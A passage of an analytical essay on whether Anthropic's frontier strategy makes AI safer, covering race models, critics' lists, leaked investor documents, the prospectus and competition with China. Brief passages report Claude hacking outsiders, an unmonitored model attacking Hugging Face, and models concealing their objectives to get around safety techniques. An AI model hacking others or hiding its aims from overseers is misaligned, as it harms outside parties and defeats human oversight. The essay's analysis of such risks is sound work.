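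The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners, and the smaller the advantage from skimping on safety. The model also has a measure of enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost, and this gives:

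s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams | Risk with five teams |
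|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams skimp on safety in this case and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it in the top row of the table eliminates the risk for three teams and cuts it from 60% to 20% for five.

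These results count against starting another frontier company, but they count less against a company that already has a long lead. When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a winner that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Anthropic's narrow lead in November 2026 looks more like that case than like a long lead.

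The model leaves out the race to the top. In it, no team can publish a safety technique that others adopt or embarrass a rival into being more careful, and every team cares equally about avoiding disaster. The model therefore cannot be used to judge whether Anthropic has made the industry safer, though it does explain why a new competitor could do harm even if all its staff mean well.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes two recent models. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. In the other, by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This differs from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous because the teams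 in that model cannot make agreements, while companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are complying. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can undermine the trust such agreements require.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied human participants in a simplified race and linked unsafe development to falling behind. If real companies behave this way, a leader that sets an example for its rivals also puts pressure on them to be less careful.

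### An invented example with three developers

Some invented numbers can help compare the effects of a good example and of added competition. Suppose two equally capable developers are racing to build very powerful AI, and each would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it got there first. The overall risk is 20% whichever wins.

A third developer of equal ability enters. Its own risk is 10%, and its example leads the other two to reduce theirs to 17%. If each is equally likely to win, the average risk is (17 + 17 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 14.7%. The newcomer has reduced the risk by 5.3 percentage points. But this gain disappears if the added competition makes all three developers hurry and raises each one's risk by 5.3 points.

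Most of the improvement in this example comes from adding a careful developer that might win. If the other developers had ignored the newcomer and stayed at 20%, its one-third chance of winning would still have lowered the average to 16.7%. Its influence on the others accounts for only the last 2 points.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that the newcomer stays too far behind to win but still persuades the others to reduce their risk to 17%. The overall risk is then 17%, compared with 13.5% if the newcomer leads and wins half the time. Leading is therefore safer than following if it adds less than 3.5 percentage points of risk by making everyone hurry. A leader might also persuade its rivals to improve by more than a follower could, which would increase the benefit of leading. Nobody has measured the added influence or the added haste well enough to compare them.

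The average is also the right measure only if the first developer's AI is the only one that matters. If all the developers finish and any of them could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk with two developers is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%. Adding the careful newcomer raises it slightly, to 1 − (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.9), or about 38%, even if nobody hurries as a result. The newcomer would have to bring the others down to about 15.7% each to keep the total at 36%. This calculation may suit biological misuse better, because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards, while the average fits the fear that the first AI to surpass people will escape control.

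### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Anthropic's critics and its chief executive argued directly about what staying at the frontier requires. Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On October 19 he wrote that Anthropic's response to criticism of its draft federal bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). He asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Mowshowitz reproduced the nine items he listed:

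- Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
- Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI development tasks.
- The company was spending heavily on computing power to accelerate its own AI research.
- Version 3.0 of the RSP had abandoned the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.
- Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, which had no binding rules on internal use of its models.
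- It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals." It later withdrew from this position.
- After the White House accord, it had commented that "you can't do safety from second place."
- It had shared a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems.

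Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions from the past year that he said had improved safety at a commercial cost:

- playing a key role in California's SB 53, when supporting AI regulation was politically risky
- putting strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying the general release of its Mythos models
- publishing his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- accepting a clash with the Pentagon
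- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing extensive risk reports and model documentation
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He considered the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business that predated his call to slow AI development. He defended the changes to the RSP and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled the last three items better, including the remark about second place, and he took responsibility for them. But he thought his own list far outweighed Calvin's. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

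Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had cost Anthropic a great deal, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A decision the company had to make anyway is weaker evidence of its principles than one it could have avoided.

The two lists largely address different points. Calvin's first four items are what a company does to stay at the frontier, and Amodei replied that a company at the frontier can do more good. Amodei's list shows what Anthropic gave up, but not that any rival changed its behavior as a result. A company in third place could also have made several of the decisions on his list, such as supporting SB 53, backing export controls and publishing detailed risk reports. But only a company with an unusually capable model could have delayed one as Anthropic delayed Mythos.

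"You can't do safety from second place" also goes further than Amodei has gone under his own name. He has written that influence is weaker without the lead, not that it disappears. The stronger version can justify almost any step that keeps a company ahead, because a precaution that gave up the lead would defeat its own purpose. If influence only weakens, the company has to ask how much each month of its lead improves safety.

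### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams. About three months after leaving, he published his criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He wrote that he had left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good. He argues that this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. He also described a gradual shift in its strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating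 it, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable.

Zarkesh also argued that this strategy rewards pessimism about other companies. If Anthropic is justified in racing because nobody else can be trusted to lead, every sign that OpenAI has become more responsible weakens that justification. People who think of themselves as altruists also find it painful to consider that their work may be doing harm, so in his account, thinking better of their rivals makes them less comfortable with their own work. He wrote that he did not recognize the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

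Zarkesh described a company with a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, which the 2013 race model calls high enmity. A team that thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster will accept more risk to win. The model treats enmity as fixed, but if being in the race makes people think worse of their rivals, the danger could grow even when the companies' actual intentions have not changed.

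This incentive is plausible, and Zarkesh's experience is some evidence for it. Anthropic's view of its rivals may still be correct, even if it is convenient. OpenAI has admitted, for example, that it was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders also have a similar incentive to think badly of Anthropic. But because of this incentive, outsiders should not rely on Anthropic's own judgment of whether its competitors are fit to lead.

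Zarkesh also praised Anthropic's research, its work on regulation and some recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety work. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes risk its lead. But Zarkesh still found the company's overall effect hard to justify. He thought it had accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by giving Chinese developers better models to learn from. He also blamed its hostility toward competitors and China for holding back cooperation.

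Zarkesh worried most about agreements to slow AI development. Any method of measuring progress will favor some companies over others and be open to reasonable objections. He feared that even Anthropic's leaders would be unable to separate their honest objections from their wish to stay ahead. He welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish data on how well its underlying models predict text, which companies normally guard closely, and called it "a true olive branch." He conceded that OpenAI might prefer this measure because it expected to benefit.

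EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reported his related point that Anthropic's example has less effect on companies that do not trust it. Distrust matters less for the hiring pressure Amodei describes, since a company that keeps losing recruits may copy a practice from a rival it dislikes. It matters much more for a joint slowdown, in which each company has to believe that the others are slowing down too.

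## What leaked investor documents and the prospectus show

Rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic can compare its public statements with what it has told investors and staff. Journalists have obtained several of its private documents, beginning with a fundraising deck in 2023. The October 2026 prospectus is public, but Anthropic wrote it for investors and is legally accountable for its accuracy.

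### The 2023 fundraising deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch described a pitch deck it had obtained, which Anthropic had prepared for its Series C, a private fundraising round. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned a frontier model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be 10 times more capable than the most powerful AI then available and would require $1 billion of spending over 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic was then seeking $300 million to bring its total funding to $1.3 billion, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a repost of the TechCrunch article.

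Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. A company raising money has an interest in making such predictions because they give investors a reason to act quickly. But the prediction was also an argument for racing, because it implied that a developer that fell behind in those years might never recover.

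A month earlier, Anthropic had publicly justified working near the frontier mainly on safety research grounds. In the deck, it gave a commercial reason for the same plan. Anthropic may sincerely hold both reasons, but only the commercial one requires a company to be among the leaders.

The deck also fits poorly with the intention to stay behind that Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern remembered hearing from Amodei. It does not flatly contradict Gwern's version, which allowed for stronger models in research, and a tenfold improvement in 18 months might have only kept pace with OpenAI. Still, a company that hopes to sell to a dozen industries will find it hard to keep its best model unreleased.

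The prediction is harder to reconcile with the promise to pause in the original RSP, which Anthropic published five months later. If the deck was right, Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier for good by pausing in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Companies exaggerate in pitch decks, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders never meant to keep the promise. But any investor who believed the deck had good reason to oppose a pause.

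### The 2025 memo on Gulf investment

On July 20, 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and reported it in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei acknowledged that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that he wished the company weren't in this position. But he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

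Amodei's reason for seeking Gulf investment was competition. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as estimating that the Middle East had at least $100 billion of capital available. Without that capital, he wrote, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data center project in January 2025.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's public argument that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The two are compatible if the investors get no control over the technology, but the money still strengthens governments that Amodei did not want to strengthen. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money. The memo concerned other countries, so it did not strictly reverse that decision, but it weakened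 any example the refusal had set.

Anthropic soon acted on the memo. In September 2025 it publicly named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025).

Anthropic had long said publicly that being at the frontier was worth some downsides, and in the memo Amodei told staff that this was one of them. That argument has no obvious limit, because whenever a rival accepts money, customers or risks that Anthropic would prefer to refuse, refusing them makes it harder to keep up. In this case competition pushed Anthropic toward a practice it disliked, which is the opposite of what a race to the top should do.

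### Later leaks

Private revenue forecasts also leaked in 2025. The Decoder reported that Anthropic hoped to increase its revenue from $4.7 billion that year to $70 billion in 2028, with more than 80% coming from businesses and developers who build on its models. By the summer of 2026, it was already growing faster than that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. The forecasts confirm that Anthropic planned to become very large, though it had never publicly promised to limit its size.

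In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei apologized for another leaked internal memo, in which he had called OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). This memo is more awkward for a company that wants to influence its rivals. One angry message, which he withdrew, is weak evidence of what he usually thinks, but it fits Zarkesh's complaint that hostility toward competitors has held back cooperation.

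### What the prospectus warned investors about

Anthropic published its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, on October 26, 2026. A prospectus has to attract investors, but it also protects the company from later claims that it hid a danger, so companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of concern than one that Anthropic had no legal reason to give.

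Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged people inside the company shared this concern. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline" as a result.

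These statements are consistent with Anthropic's public warnings but differ in emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic discussed harms to other people only as possible costs to itself. Prospectuses are supposed to inform investors about risks to their investment, so this is partly a criticism of prospectuses in general. Chakravorti proposed a separate public statement about the risks to everyone else, which he considered appropriate for a public benefit corporation.

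Anthropic listed its candor about the dangers of AI as a risk because its statements "may be used against us in litigation." In November, the four nonprofits suing to stop new AI models used such statements against Anthropic in their lawsuit.

### AI that improves AI

In June 2026, days after Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft of the prospectus, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published an account of how the company's models were speeding up its work. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this was leading toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. At the same time, Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

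Anthropic gave investors a different argument about recursive self-improvement. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to achieve this, which it calls "closing the loop", and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet Anthropic also warned in the filing that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behavior could undermine this work or introduce flaws into future models. As Claude takes over more of the company's work, some processes could become difficult for people "to understand and control".

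The public and investor versions present the same facts but different conclusions. The June account supported a pause, while the prospectus presented the same acceleration as necessary for survival. These positions are consistent if Anthropic wants everyone to stop but intends to compete until they do. Competing still gives it a financial interest in the development it most wants the world to restrain.

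The passage on the RSP's automated-research threshold changed quickly. Zinner compared the three versions:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice such an acceleration in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models |

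In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as past the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the unredacted August Risk Report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November decision relied on forecasts, and Anthropic had kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment because they could "accelerate other AI developers".

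Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed the company through its safety publications could therefore have missed one of its most important findings under the RSP. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

### Willingness to forgo profit

Anthropic told investors that it might delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use after assessing its dangers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the company decides case by case, and a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process. The statement warns shareholders that safety may cost them money, but it does not commit the company to any particular sacrifice.

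Amodei had published his list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety five days before the filing. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus, by contrast, played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Critics of Anthropic's safety record and people about to buy its shares want to hear different things. Both documents could be true, but the difference between them is a reason to judge Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices by the ones it actually makes.

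Sharma suggested that before boards approve a launch, they test such promises by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably have survived such a delay, since its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million and Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion. Customers would also have kept paying for existing models.

A long slowdown would be harder to afford. By November Anthropic had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the computing power could serve existing customers or safety research, so a slowdown in new models would not waste all of it. But the company can comfortably afford these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, which for an AI developer probably means releasing better models.

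The voting structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might object to a delay. Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. This also leaves outside investors with little power to insist on restraint. Sharma explained that to enforce the trust's founding agreement in court, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. So the decision to give up profit belongs mainly to the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considered a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

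### Slowing down alone

Anthropic told investors and the public much the same thing about whether it would slow down by itself. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps in Amodei's plan for slowing AI only if the whole industry did. This matches what Amodei wrote in September and the current RSP.

Anthropic's pause in late November was consistent with the prospectus, since the company had told investors that it might withhold models. The pause applied only to general release, so Anthropic could keep using its strongest models for the research it had described to investors as essential.

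## Competition with China as a reason to keep scaling

Anthropic urges the industry to slow down while building stronger models itself, partly because of its business plan and partly because of competition with China. The company argues that if developers in democratic countries stopped, the Chinese government might be the first to control the most powerful AI. Anthropic made this argument before it rewrote the RSP, and it is directly relevant to the policy because a promise to stop alone looks like a much greater sacrifice if a rival abroad will continue regardless.

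### How the argument developed

Amodei set out the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling quickly, securing its chip supply, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

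Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close, in some respects, to the performance of American models at lower cost. Some people concluded that limits on chip exports had failed, but Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay, discussed on LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". Companies tend to use efficiency gains to build smarter models, he argued, so the country with more chips would still be ahead. He also thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one once AI systems could help build better ones. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described his position more critically, as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by China.

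In September 2025 Anthropic applied the argument to its own customers. It had already restricted service in China, and it now refused any company majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever that company operated. It feared that foreign subsidiaries could obtain its technology and further military uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban was therefore a real sacrifice, but rivals had not matched it by that December, when Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that no other frontier company had gone as far. Anthropic had also decided in the summer of 2025 to seek investment from Gulf monarchies, so its rule restricted access to its models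 but not investment from authoritarian governments.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. One of the five dangers he saw was that whoever built and controlled this "country", for example a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor", might use it to dominate the world. Anthropic says much less about the corporate actor when it makes its case about China.

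### The argument step by step

Anthropic published its fullest version in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a future in which the United States is far ahead with one in which China has nearly caught up. The case runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI would strengthen authoritarian rule. Dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace those people. It could also shift the military balance, since a government might put a model's new abilities to use within weeks.
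2. Computing power largely decides who builds such AI first, and American and allied companies make the best chips. One analysis that Anthropic cited expected the Chinese company Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.
3. Chinese developers stay close by getting around the controls. They smuggle chips, rent them abroad, and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.
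4. If the United States closed these routes, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
5. A lead leaves room for caution. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.
6. A lead also gives the United States bargaining strength, so talks with China about safety have the best prospects when the American advantage is large.

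Many people who dislike the export controls would accept the first step. The dispute is mostly about the last three.

By September 2026 Amodei had made negotiation an explicit part of his plan. In the final step of his proposal for slowing AI, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November he restated this as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In two years he had added negotiation to his goal of outpacing China, and he still supported the controls.

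### What it does to a promise to stop

A careless American rival would be enough to justify dropping the unilateral pause, as version 3.0 of the RSP does. But China makes the problem harder to solve, because even if Congress required every American developer to stop at the same threshold, the law would not bind the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Chinese competition could also release Anthropic from promises that remain in the policy. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead might not apply if even one secretive developer is only a few months behind. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, and Anthropic thinks Chinese developers' safety practices fall short of American ones. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of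 overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If these figures are representative, Chinese companies' weak safety practices make Anthropic's conditional promises less likely to apply.

In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the same passage he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if Anthropic reached that conclusion, China would still be building AI and the argument against stopping alone would be just as strong.

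### How far behind China is

In May Anthropic estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and said such estimates were uncertain. In late 2026 the strongest Chinese models with public weights were still some months behind. Comparing released models can understate or overstate the American lead, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have also begun to withhold their best work.

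A gap of several months is small if Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic attributes the closeness to the workarounds. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

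Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The gap may also have narrowed because following is cheaper than leading, since a follower already knows which methods work. In that case, closing the loopholes would widen the gap by less than Anthropic expects.

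Chinese executives confirm that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Liang also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. This is good evidence that chip limits slow Chinese developers, but not that the delay is a year or more.

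Theft could erase any of these leads. Keeping chips out of China helps much less if China can copy the finished model, and Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 security to stop theft by a state.

### Whether anyone has spent a lead on caution

Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safer. He thought coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. That is hard to reconcile with the present lead of several months. A country that far ahead would fall behind if it slowed down by a year, unless its rival slowed down too. A lead of 12 to 24 months might be long enough, but it exists only in Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028.

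Distillation partly weakens the argument that competition with China requires continued scaling. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by learning from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and withholding the strongest models from general release would give them less to copy. This is also a reason not to release ever stronger models in the meantime, which was one of Shaya Zarkesh's complaints about Anthropic.

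Companies have occasionally given up part of a lead. Anthropic held back its first Claude for about six months, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. The best example for Anthropic's argument is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government would have been the first to use a system that can find software flaws and chain them together. An American company was ahead, and defenders benefited from its decision to wait. But the delays lasted weeks or months, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was at stake as well as America's lead over China.

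The US government has been less willing to give up some of its lead for safety. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Anthropic expects a lead to make governments more comfortable with safety rules, but Trump treated it as a reason to avoid them, and it is not clear that a larger lead would change his mind.

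### Whether the argument feeds the race

Critics think this way of talking about China helps create the competition it describes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a specific concern about China in 2021 and 2022. The United States then supported American companies' pursuit of human-level AI while trying to slow China down, and it imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. Anthropic had no product on sale then, so it did not start the rivalry, but it has since become one of the most prominent advocates of the controls.

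In one paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the same paper describes 2026 as a probable "breakaway opportunity for American AI", which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

In the model of racing teams by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the winner more careful, as Anthropic argues, but enmity toward rivals makes the winner less careful. If doubling a country's lead also doubled the enmity, the country would be no more careful than before. Nobody has measured how much export controls and public warnings about the Chinese Communist Party raise hostility on either side.

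Chinese state media have objected. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. This is weak evidence that the argument has made agreement harder, since China would oppose the chip controls whatever tone American companies used to defend them.

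Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* raises a more basic objection. It accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that rules for something so dangerous must apply beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying what frontier developers do, and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would take a long time to build and might never gain real power over the United States or China. Still, the objection identifies a limit of export controls, which can delay a dangerous Chinese model but give nobody a say in how safely China builds it.

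The premise that China will not stop is also less certain than the argument requires. In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by calling for coordination, and China, being behind, has more to gain from a joint slowdown. But Washington has not publicly tested his position by offering one.

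### Safety contacts between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments had held official AI talks only once before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that this channel did not continue after the change of American president. Contacts resumed in 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials hold the first AI dialogue, in Geneva |
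| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI |
| September 2026 | The two sides establish the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary |

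China's foreign ministry confirmed the May agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The official Chinese list of results from the September summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. It describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

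On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) pointed out that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged both governments to discuss a slowdown. On November 20, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). As he described it, this goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

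Anthropic can fairly say that controls and talks have gone together, since the dialogue began while the United States was restricting chips. By November, new American curbs on AI chips were among the strains on what CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called a fragile détente. Some circumstantial evidence also supports the claim that a lead helps. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote in reaction to Mythos that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun." A month after Mythos was released, the two presidents agreed to talk. However, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) pointed to the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI, which would have given both governments a reason to talk regardless of who was ahead.

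Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while competing. *China US launch AI dialogue* describes a Chinese expert who considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and communication about incidents. The two governments agreed to this narrow kind of cooperation in 2026. A joint slowdown would be a much larger request, because China would have to accept limits on its progress while US controls continued to hold it back.

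## Researchers and capital drawn by a safety reputation

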